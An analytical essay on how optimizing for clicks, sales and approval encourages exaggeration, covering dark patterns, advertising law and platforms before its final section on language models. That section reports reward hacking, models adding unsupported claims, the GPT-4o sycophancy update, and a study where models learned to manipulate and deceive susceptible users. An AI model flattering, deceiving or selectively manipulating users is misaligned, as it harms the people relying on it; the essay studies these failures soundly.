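StubHub's customers wanted tickets, but Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran an experiment on a product that few people wanted, a data protection and identity theft plan. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged anyone and told participants the truth at the end.

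Strahilevitz (2022), in slides on a California privacy regulator's website, reports that 11 percent of people accepted the plan when shown a neutral screen, 26 percent when shown mild dark patterns, and 42 percent when shown aggressive ones. If 11 percent is the share who really wanted the plan, then most of the people who accepted it under either mild or aggressive dark patterns did not want it.

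Those figures leave out people who quit the experiment before finishing. Counting them as refusals lowers the aggressive figure from 42 to 37 percent and the mild one from 26 to 25, which implies that roughly one person in eight quit the aggressive version. A company that looked only at customers who finished the process would therefore overestimate how well pressure worked. Even after the correction, though, the aggressive version got more than three times as many sign-ups as the neutral one.

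Hiding options may influence people more than visual emphasis does. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie notices, which ask visitors for permission to track them. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the other choices behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while visual changes had smaller effects.

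### Real deadlines, reminders and rivals

The plainest defense of sellers and fundraisers is that many of their warnings are true. Shops do run out of stock, and elections do have dates. Mathur and colleagues found no fault with 236 of the 393 countdown timers, and they acknowledge that experts may disagree about whether some of these, such as a timer showing how long a shopper has to order with free shipping, are dark patterns.

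An honest deadline also loses sales, because the seller must turn away anyone who arrives late. The South African lender lost borrowers when it shortened the application period. A shop with a fake countdown sells to late customers as well as those who hurried, so wherever urgency raises sales, a fake countdown will tend to beat a real one in tests.

A deadline can also serve as a reminder. The Obama campaign urged supporters who hadn't yet given not to wait until the last minute, and someone who had meant to donate but forgotten would have reason to be grateful. Pre-set choices can help in the same way. Posner and colleagues note that people often approve of defaults they know about, including retirement savings plans. But a test counts a donation from someone who needed reminding the same as one from someone who believed a false deadline, so its results can't distinguish the two.

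*Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, examines an argument made by some opponents of new laws, that motivated consumers can protect themselves. Evidence from donors and ticket buyers is mixed. Among donors who had already started one weekly series, the effect of the ticked box had disappeared by the fourth week. But two-thirds of the weekly series came from people who had never started one before, and a campaign can keep finding new donors. At StubHub, people who had visited the site at least ten times still spent 15 percent more when the fee appeared late. They presumably knew there would be a fee, but still had to work it out for every ticket they considered.

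The fear of losing customers to rivals is harder to dismiss. Ticketmaster also added its fees at checkout in 2015, so a StubHub price that included the fee could look high beside a Ticketmaster price that didn't. Some visitors who left after seeing upfront prices may have gone to a competitor whose real price was no lower. If so, part of the 21 percent gain came from matching rivals' pricing, and the gain would have been smaller if every ticket site had shown full prices. A company can't find this out by testing its own pages, because its rivals' pages stay the same during the test.

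Fundraisers face a similar problem with the number of emails they send. Obama's staff found that sending more did no measurable harm and that few people unsubscribed, although the email director admitted that even his own father found the volume irritating. Eight years later, Trump's campaign was sending an average of 15 emails a day. Unsubscribing is a weak measure of fatigue because people can stay on a list and stop reading. It also misses the effect on other campaigns. Suppose ten campaigns write to the same supporters, and an extra email from one raises $1,000 but tires people of appeals, costing each of the ten $300 in later gifts. The sender still gains $700, while the ten together lose $2,000. The sender would see a net gain from the email even if it tracked its donors for years.

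## What has limited exaggeration in advertising, and how well did it work?

StubHub made more money by showing its fee late in checkout, even though customers saw the full price before they paid. A pre-ticked box raised more money through WinRed, even though donors could ask for refunds. Some stronger restraints make exaggeration do worse in tests, because readers stop responding to it or because the seller starts counting the losses it causes later. Others keep an exaggerated version from running, however well it would have done.

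### Snow reports and the skiers who checked them

Most winter mornings, ski resorts report how much snow fell in the past 24 hours. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, collected 56,402 of these reports from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada over four seasons from 2004 to 2008. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches a day, compared with 1.22 inches estimated by a National Weather Service model.

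Resorts may simply stand where more snow falls, so the researchers also compared weekends with weekdays. An extra inch is worth more to a resort on a Saturday, when more people are free to ski and can still choose where to go. Actual snowfall hardly varies with the day of the week, but resorts reported 0.24 inches (about 22 percent) more on weekend mornings. The government model showed a difference of only 0.07 inches, which could easily be chance. Many resorts seem to have been accurate, but perhaps 10 to 15 percent added half an inch or more on weekends. The weekend excess was larger at resorts with slopes for experts, who care most about fresh snow.

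This could happen without a policy of lying. Employees measure the snow, sometimes at several spots, and send the numbers to the marketing department. Someone might round 1.4 inches up to 2 on a Saturday, or use the reading from the summit instead of the one from halfway up. When the model showed less than half an inch, resorts were more likely to report snow on a weekend than on a weekday.

By Nelson's argument about repeat purchase, ski resorts should be honest, because skiers discover the truth as soon as they arrive, many of them return to the same mountains, and resorts seldom go out of business. But skiers discover the truth only after they have made the drive.

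On January 8, 2009, the website SkiReport.com updated its iPhone app so that skiers could easily post their own reports from the chairlift. These appeared below the resort's official snowfall figure, where people still at home could read them. One skier wrote that Jackson Hole had received "more like 0" inches that day, not 15. In an earlier version of their paper, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) concluded that resorts with good phone reception basically stopped exaggerating on weekends. By 2016 they called the result only suggestive, because those resorts might differ in other ways and new technology such as slopeside webcams might also have contributed.

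The figures in Zinman and Zitzewitz's online appendix justify the caution. The weekend excess at resorts with good reception fell by 0.17 to 0.24 inches relative to other resorts, about as much as the whole original effect. But in the simplest version of the calculation, the excess at resorts with good reception fell only from 0.16 inches to 0.13, while at the others it rose from 0.04 to 0.25. The app explains the relative drop only if the excess would otherwise have risen by the same amount at the resorts with good reception.

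Skiers had also become somewhat suspicious on their own. The 2012 version measured visits to resort websites before 10 a.m. On weekdays, each extra inch of snow a resort reported brought more visits to its site. On weekends, extra inches apparently brought no more visits, although visits still responded to the government's figures. If exaggeration was attracting so few people, even a small risk of public embarrassment might have been enough to stop it.

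### Making the seller pay for disappointment

A seller who offers a money-back guarantee loses money when customers are disappointed. In the snow study, 59 percent of resorts offered such a guarantee, typically a full refund of the day's lift ticket to anyone who quit after one run. On weekdays, resorts with and without a guarantee both reported about 24 percent more snow than nearby weather stations. On weekends, resorts with a guarantee reported 25 percent more snow than the stations, while those without one reported 44 percent more.

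Resorts choose whether to offer refunds, and offering them costs an honest resort little, so the guarantee may be a sign of honesty rather than its cause. A guarantee also depends on customers being able to tell what they got. Skiers can tell after one run that the snow is missing. Liquozone's guarantee cost its makers little because buyers couldn't tell that the medicine had done nothing.

### How Google measured a delayed cost

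Google found that people who have seen or clicked on poor advertisements in its search results become less inclined to click on later ones, an effect the company calls ads blindness. Good advertisements have the opposite effect. A short A/B test measures the immediate extra clicks from an additional advertisement but misses most of the clicks lost because of it in the coming months.

As Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a page with more advertisements gets 10 percent more clicks than the ordinary page in January but only 9 percent more in March. Users may have learned to ignore advertisements, or the extra ones may suit March's searches less well. Such seasonal changes can easily be larger than the effect of learning.

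Google solved this by ending the test and then showing both groups the same page, without the extra advertisements. If the people who used to see them now click 2 percent less than the others, the difference must come from their earlier experience. Google calls this stage the post-period. It gives no answer until the test is over, and a test can take months.

To follow the learning as it happened, Google ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day it picked a new random group from the users who normally got the ordinary page, and showed them the page with more advertisements for that day only. These newcomers saw the same page as the long-term group, but without weeks of practice at ignoring it. The gap between the two groups on a given day measures how much the long-term group has learned so far. In ten such tests, the change in users' willingness to click roughly followed one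 curve:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the speed of learning. If half the change happens in 40 days, k is about 0.017. After two weeks, 22 percent of the change has happened, and after three months, 79 percent has. A company that judged its pages on two-week tests would miss most of the damage.

Three months is too long to wait before every decision, so Hohnhold and colleagues used their long tests to build a model that predicts users' later behavior from things Google can measure immediately. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this behavior depended on how relevant the advertisements were and how good the pages they linked to were. In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which advertisements appear, to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search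 results by about half over two years, and its researchers report that both users and the business benefited.

Few recorded cases have such a clear link from test to published page. Google had good reason to act because it owns the whole page. When a misleading message leads people to ignore advertisements, its advertiser bears only a small part of the harm, and the rest falls on Google and the other advertisers. The method also depends on users noticing that something was wrong.

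### What the law forbids

Sellers can choose whether to offer refunds or run long tests, but a law can forbid a claim no matter how many people respond to it. The first US federal law of this kind was the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, passed partly in response to the patent-medicine trade. It banned false statements on labels and made manufacturers disclose ingredients such as alcohol and morphine. But it didn't cover advertisements, so a manufacturer could remove a false claim from the label and keep making it in newspapers.

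In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that even on labels, the act covered false statements about what a medicine was, but not about what it cured. Congress banned false curative claims on labels the next year, but only where the seller intended to defraud. This intent requirement was poorly suited to exaggeration that selection can produce without anyone intending it.

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. In 1931 the Supreme Court overturned the agency's order against Marmola, a supposed cure for obesity, because the FTC had not shown that competitors were harmed. A 1938 amendment also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so the FTC no longer had to show harm to competitors if an ad deceived customers.

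Proving a claim false is still difficult when it concerns a credence quality. In a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy made by Pfizer, the FTC announced that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The agency dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but this principle of substantiation has governed American advertising since. Making a claim without evidence is unlawful even if the claim later turns out to be true. For many health claims, the FTC has demanded tests or studies by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts (definition quoted in Arnold & Porter, *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising*, 2011).

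Requiring advertisers to substantiate their claims removes unsupported drafts before readers can choose among them, much as Hopkins's chemists did. It also excludes some true claims that cost too much to prove. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that the policy should be more flexible because the US Constitution protects commercial speech that isn't deceptive.

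### What happened when false claims disappeared

In January 2008 Kellogg began advertising its Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal as "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%". The cereal had not changed. In April 2009 the FTC made the company stop.

Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, used the purchases of tens of thousands of American households to track sales after this order and three similar ones. The other orders concerned Activia yogurt, the yogurt drink DanActive, and Airborne, a supplement that supposedly fought colds. Monthly revenue for the four products fell by 12 to 67 percent. Sales of comparable products that were unlikely to be substitutes, such as Quaker's hot oatmeal, showed no such drop. Revenue from the cereal fell most sharply among households that had never bought it before the claim appeared.

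The companies went on advertising at close to their usual levels, so a drop in advertising doesn't explain the losses. But the orders also made national news, so some people may have stopped buying because they had read that the claim was false, and others because they no longer saw it. Either way, the losses are strong evidence that false claims about benefits people can't easily check had been raising sales.

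Kellogg may well have profited overall. Rao and Wang estimate that the claim brought in $105 million of revenue over 32 months, if it caused the whole rise in the cereal's market share. The company later set up a $4 million fund to settle a class action, which a 4 percent profit margin on the extra sales would have covered.

Companies often replaced false claims with a weaker version of the same message. Kellogg brought back one television advertisement with its old pictures and a new voiceover that claimed less. Activia's website dropped the words "shown in several clinical studies", but its general pitch hardly changed. A company can weaken its claims further, until they are *puffery*, praise too vague to test. American law generally allows puffery, on the theory that no reasonable buyer relies on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court classified Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better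 Pizza." as puffery.

Advertisers can't fully avoid these limits by using vaguer wording. Hopkins thought that superlatives sold little, and the four brands lost sales even though they kept advertising. Leaving information out may work better. In an interview for Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *Office Hours*, Rao says that food labels such as "no high-fructose corn syrup" can draw attention to one feature of a product while obscuring others, and can lead shoppers to less healthy choices. Such a label can be true, so a rule against unsupported claims doesn't prohibit it.

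Buyers may also reach the same product by another route. An FTC action shut down advertisements disguised as news reports for products such as acai "cleanses" and teeth whiteners, but the websites selling the products stayed open. *Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising* (Rao, 2018) found that interest in the products fell, although some people arrived through ordinary advertisements instead. The ordinary advertisements drew far fewer new visitors, according to an interview in *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight Loss Berry?* (Nguyen and Bhattacharjy, 2022). Only part of the trade therefore moved to them after the shutdown.

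### Making advertisers correct themselves

People can go on believing a claim long after advertisers stop making it. Warner-Lambert and its predecessors had advertised Listerine mouthwash for a century as protection against colds. The FTC found it no more effective than warm water, according to Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine*. In *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order for corrective advertising. The company's next $10 million of Listerine advertising, about a year's budget, had to include the sentence "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity."

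The FTC wanted the correction to begin "Contrary to prior advertising", but the judges removed those words as humiliating. The company could still surround the correction with praise, and Time magazine expected it to hide the admission among claims about bad breath.

The court allowed such orders when advertisements had done much to create or reinforce a false belief and the belief would outlast them. Two decades passed before the FTC litigated another case, over Doan's back-pain pills (Gupta, 2023, *Correcting Corrective Advertising*). It won partly with a survey taken six months after the advertisements stopped. Commissioner Orson Swindle disagreed about the correction, calling the evidence that the belief had lingered "extremely weak" (Swindle, 1999, *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*).

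Gupta concludes that research generally supports the remedy and that the FTC neglects it mainly because the cases take so much work. A company usually has to stop making a false claim but doesn't have to tell its customers that it misled them. Refunds have also become harder to obtain, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the legal route the FTC had used most often to get them. The FTC had returned more than $11 billion to consumers that way in the preceding four years.

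### Rules on fees and deadlines

Hidden fees and false deadlines are easier to police than health claims, because an inspector can find them by using the seller's website. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in any price they advertise. For other products, the FTC can use the general ban on deception against a misleading price or a fake countdown, but it has to prove deception in each case. Some states go further, including California, which has required all-inclusive prices for most consumer goods and services since July 2024.

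Since April 2025, British law has required sellers in any trade to include mandatory charges in the advertised price. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the law, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Under EU law, leaving unavoidable charges out of an offer can also count as misleading. Both the EU and the UK ban sellers outright from rushing people into buying by falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time. Since 2024 a separate EU law has barred online platforms from designing pages that deceive or manipulate their users.

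An industry-wide rule can solve a problem StubHub could not solve alone, because rivals can no longer look cheaper by hiding their fees. The fees may stay as high as before, though, and sellers can still pressure people with real deadlines.

### Complaints from rivals

Competitors often spot a dubious claim before a regulator does, and they have money at stake. The US advertising industry has made use of this since 1971, when it set up the National Advertising Division to examine whether challenged claims are true. A business, trade group or consumer can bring a challenge, and if the advertiser refuses to cooperate, the division can refer the case to the FTC.

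Gupta calls the system highly effective and well respected in the trade. In 2021 it reviewed 149 cases and heard 18 appeals, which is very few compared with the number of advertisements Americans see. Compliance in those cases is also weak evidence about the advertisements that nobody challenged. Rivals have good reason to complain about a false comparison with their own product, but much less reason to complain about a misleading habit the whole trade shares. Brewers who used the same methods as Schlitz, for example, could have advertised them too instead of complaining.

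### Platforms that demote clickbait

Social media platforms can also restrain exaggeration by using their software to show a post to fewer people. In August 2014 Facebook announced that it would demote clickbait. To identify it, Facebook would measure how long people stayed away after clicking a link, reasoning that someone who came straight back was probably disappointed. It would also compare the number of clicks with the number of people who discussed or shared the story. In 2016 it added software that recognized the wording of headlines that withheld information or misled readers.

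Upworthy's audience had already fallen sharply by then, soon after Facebook began in December 2013 to favor articles it considered higher quality. The timing makes Facebook a plausible cause, but a site that relies on a few very popular stories can also lose readers after an exceptional month. In 2014 Upworthy also introduced its own new measure, "attention minutes", which counted how long people spent with a story instead of whether they clicked.

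Publishers can also learn to satisfy a new measure. Once comments and shares helped a post spread, some publishers asked readers to tag a friend, or to "like" the post if they had a certain star sign. In December 2017 Facebook announced that it would also demote this "engagement bait".

Demoting an unpaid headline costs a platform little, but removing a misleading advertisement means losing a paying customer. Keeping the advertisement may only slightly reduce the time users spend on the platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,810 Facebook users installed a browser extension. Hiding 82 percent of a user's advertisements increased the time spent on the platform by only 6 percent. If the effect were proportional, removing misleading advertisements that made up 5 percent of the total would increase it by about 0.4 percent. The gain would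 be larger if people dislike misleading advertisements more than ordinary ones, but many victims don't recognize them. The platform could sell the empty spaces to other advertisers, though usually for less, since those advertisers had been outbid.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta, Facebook's owner, projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95 percent probability of fraud, and it charged higher prices to those it merely suspected. Meta said that the 10 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the higher prices were meant to discourage fraud. But suspected advertisers who paid the higher prices stayed on the platform, and Meta earned more from each of their advertisements.

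## What happens when language models are trained on clicks, sales, votes or user approval?

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on the text an advertiser has written for a Facebook ad, and the advertiser can run up to five versions at once. A language model has written the suggestions since November 2023. Meta first trained it to imitate ads that a larger model and human contractors had rewritten. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a new version, AdLlama, on people's past clicks.

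### Learning from past clicks

Facebook advertisers were already testing several of their own texts with the same picture and target audience. Meta paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner, which gave it about 7 million comparisons. It used them to train a reward model with the same formula that developers apply to raters' choices. Each text had at least 2,000 views, so a comparison reflected many people's responses rather than one rater's opinion.

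The reward model picked the winner in about 57 percent of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Chance decided many of the contests, which limited how accurate the model could be. Suppose two texts get 2,000 views each, and one has a true click-through rate of 3 percent while the other's is 5 percent higher, at 3.15 percent. The expected counts are 60 and 63 clicks, but chance typically moves the gap by about 11 clicks. The better text would finish ahead only about 61 percent of the time, so even a perfect predictor couldn't beat 61 percent on such pairs.

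Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, when they trained a model to write product titles for an Alibaba shopping platform. Accuracy was 52.3 percent when they trained on products with no more than 100 views, and 57.6 percent when they trained on products with more than 500.

Even a weak reward model can change a language model a great deal, because training uses its scores over and over. Jiang and colleagues found that they could reliably keep raising AdLlama's score, but after a certain point its advertisements became irrelevant or repetitive, a problem known as reward hacking. AdLlama also tended to write too much, so they added a penalty for length. To decide when to stop training, they used a second reward model built from different data and a small number of human comparisons.

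From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 American advertisers and the imitation model to the rest. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative gain of 6.7 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 34, and the data are compatible with a true gain from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing version more often, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more versions.

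Training on clicks therefore seems to have produced more clicks, but the experiment doesn't show what else the training favored. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, and they don't report whether purchases rose. They also report no measure of truthfulness in the paper or its supplement. The model works from the advertiser's original text, so any new selling point it adds is a guess. Advertisers must approve each version before it runs, and because they know their own products, they could reject some invented claims, though they may also approve a flattering one.

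Alibaba's experiment shows more clearly what training added to the model's existing ability. With a simple prompt, the untrained model wrote titles that drew 9.83 percent fewer clicks than human-written ones. Showing a model good titles to imitate almost closed the gap. Training on clicks then put it 4.76 percent ahead in a two-week test.

The training data came from live shoppers, who saw five machine-written titles for each of 200,000 products alongside the human-written one. Because some titles could have won by chance, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on a second group of shoppers and gave half weight to any title that didn't win in both. Across all the platform's traffic since late 2024, the gain has been 1.11 percent. The human-written titles were often strings of keywords, while the model's were shorter and easier to read, so some of the extra clicks may have been due to readability.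 The main results include no check on accuracy.

### Adding a reward for sales

The Chinese search company Baidu scored its advertisements partly on accuracy. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search advertisements, adding rewards one at a time. The first covered only length and format. The second was the predicted conversion rate, here the share of people shown an advertisement who click and then do what the advertiser wants, such as placing an order. The third penalized overused phrases. The fourth rewarded "semantic quality", which combines factual correctness, relevance to the product, and avoidance of risky content such as exaggerated claims.

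| Rewards in use | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus varied wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| All of these, with some penalties tied to particular words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversion and cut semantic quality by a quarter. Because the starting model was the same each time, this is good evidence that the reward caused the decline. But semantic quality is a blended measure, so the advertisements may have become less relevant rather than less true.

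Rewarding semantic quality restored it, but predicted conversion fell from 0.320 to 0.184 percent. Baidu may have given up fewer sales than this drop suggests, because the conversion figures are a model's predictions and part of the earlier rise may have been reward hacking.

In a live test, the final system's conversion rate was 9.19 percent higher than that of Baidu's older production model. About 94 percent of its texts passed the company's compliance screening, up from 73 percent. Baidu could therefore penalize exaggeration and still improve sales. But Wang and colleagues don't report a live test of the version without those penalties, so we don't know how much the penalties reduced sales, if at all.

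### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for specific kinds of misleading content. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed both models to stay faithful to the source.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages and each character chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the message that most characters had chosen. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' comments on both messages.

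The characters saw the messages but not the sources, so they could seldom have spotted an invented claim. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised soft, flexible silicone. The product description didn't mention silicone, so the claim was unsupported, though it may well be true.

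GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. The table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
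| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning here. The checker looked for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would flag a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that the model added from its training data. Populist language meant phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which aren't necessarily false.

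The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing invented figures rose under text feedback from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, far more than chance would explain. For Llama, the number fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts also became more popular with the simulated audience. So rewarding popularity didn't lead both models to invent more figures, even on the same task.

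The sales result is weaker than it looks in the abstract that El and Zou presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, which pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the sales increase came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. The election figures come from two different models, pairing Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation.

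The 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation for Llama is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the checker three times on each version. In two of those runs, it flagged 2.54 percent of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole reported increase comes from the third run. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more, but its pitches sold hardly any better than before, so it is hard to describe the extra misrepresentation as a trade-off for better sales.

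A second set of simulated shoppers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country, provides better support for El and Zou's conclusion. With this audience, text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and all three checks of the trained model found higher rates than any check of the original. Still, the difference is only between about 37 misleading pitches and 25, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in eight. Populist language rose again, but election disinformation didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

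El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between pitches for 49 products. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent, they preferred the one that Llama wrote after text feedback. The share was about the same among the simulated shoppers, so the improvement wasn't just specific to GPT-4o-mini. But the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and El and Zou don't report whether the inaccurate pitches did better than the accurate ones. They acknowledge that real customers might also know enough to reject some of the invented claims.

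Any training can change a model's behavior, so comparing the trained and untrained models doesn't isolate the effect of the audience's choices. To isolate it, El and Zou would have needed to train another version of each model on messages picked at random. If that version had produced just as many made-up figures, the audience's preferences couldn't have been the cause.

### More claims, and more false ones

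Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, isolated the effect of selection more cleanly by leaving the model that wrote the replies unchanged. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Some participants talked to versions of Llama that wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations then chose the reply it predicted would shift the person's opinion most.

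This is the same procedure as keeping the best of ten advertising drafts. It increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues give the baseline as 7.3 points in the version of the study accepted by *Science*. The procedure also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The replies came from the same models as before, so choosing among them caused the decline.

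The result was different when another version of Llama learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It became no more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, perhaps because GPT-4o, a more capable model, had conducted many of those conversations. Training on successful messages therefore doesn't have to make a model less truthful.

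The reward model seems to have favored replies with more factual claims. Selecting replies with it added 1.15 checkable claims to the average conversation. Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to make replies more persuasive. The largest Llama model made more inaccurate claims when told to use made-up information, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

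Inaccuracy may therefore have spread by accompanying something else that worked, as the word "overnight" could in an ad that also offered a free sample. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers led the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts as it keeps adding more, and turn to weaker material. An advertiser who runs out of true selling points faces a similar problem, but the model's false claims needn't be any bolder than its true ones.

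Selection had a smaller effect on commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, adding an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from.

Some of the largest losses of accuracy in the study came from prompting alone, without any selection. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share rated accurate was 62 percent instead of 78 percent, which works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation rather than about two.

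The March 2025 version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI changed the model's training between the two versions but hasn't published the details, so the comparison can't show whether training on human approval caused these differences.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

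OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had tried to make better use of recent data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the users' clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

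Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI ran an A/B test of the update with a small number of users, a method it says draws on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update. The company's standard evaluations looked good too, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

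Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped both to train the update and to evaluate it. A fault that users liked could survive training and then improve the test results. Meta reduced this risk for AdLlama by checking it with a separate reward model and human judges, although that reward model also learned from clicks. OpenAI's expert testers provided its independent check, but the company overruled them.

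By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI recognized a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since promised to block launches over problems with traits such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

The OpenAI case is the only one here in which a company trained a widely used chatbot on its users' approval and then described what went wrong. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes.

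OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it will do less about bad advice whose effects they never trace back to the chatbot. Google's long tests of advertising had a similar limit.

### Learning whom to manipulate

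An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately.

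An example shows why training would produce this strategy. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible to manipulation. A manipulative answer gets a thumbs-up from 90 percent of them and 10 percent of other users, while an honest answer gets one from half of each group. A model that manipulates everyone has an approval rate of 11.6 percent, so training would discourage it. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 50.8 percent, slightly more than an honest one. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find about two in which the model manipulated the user.

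Mail-order firms had to buy lists of people who had answered bold advertisements before, while a chatbot can look for signs of susceptibility in what each person writes. Simulated users may reveal these signs more readily than real ones, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often a deployed model would succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, but a strategy that works on one person in fifty would barely affect an average across everyone in their experiment.

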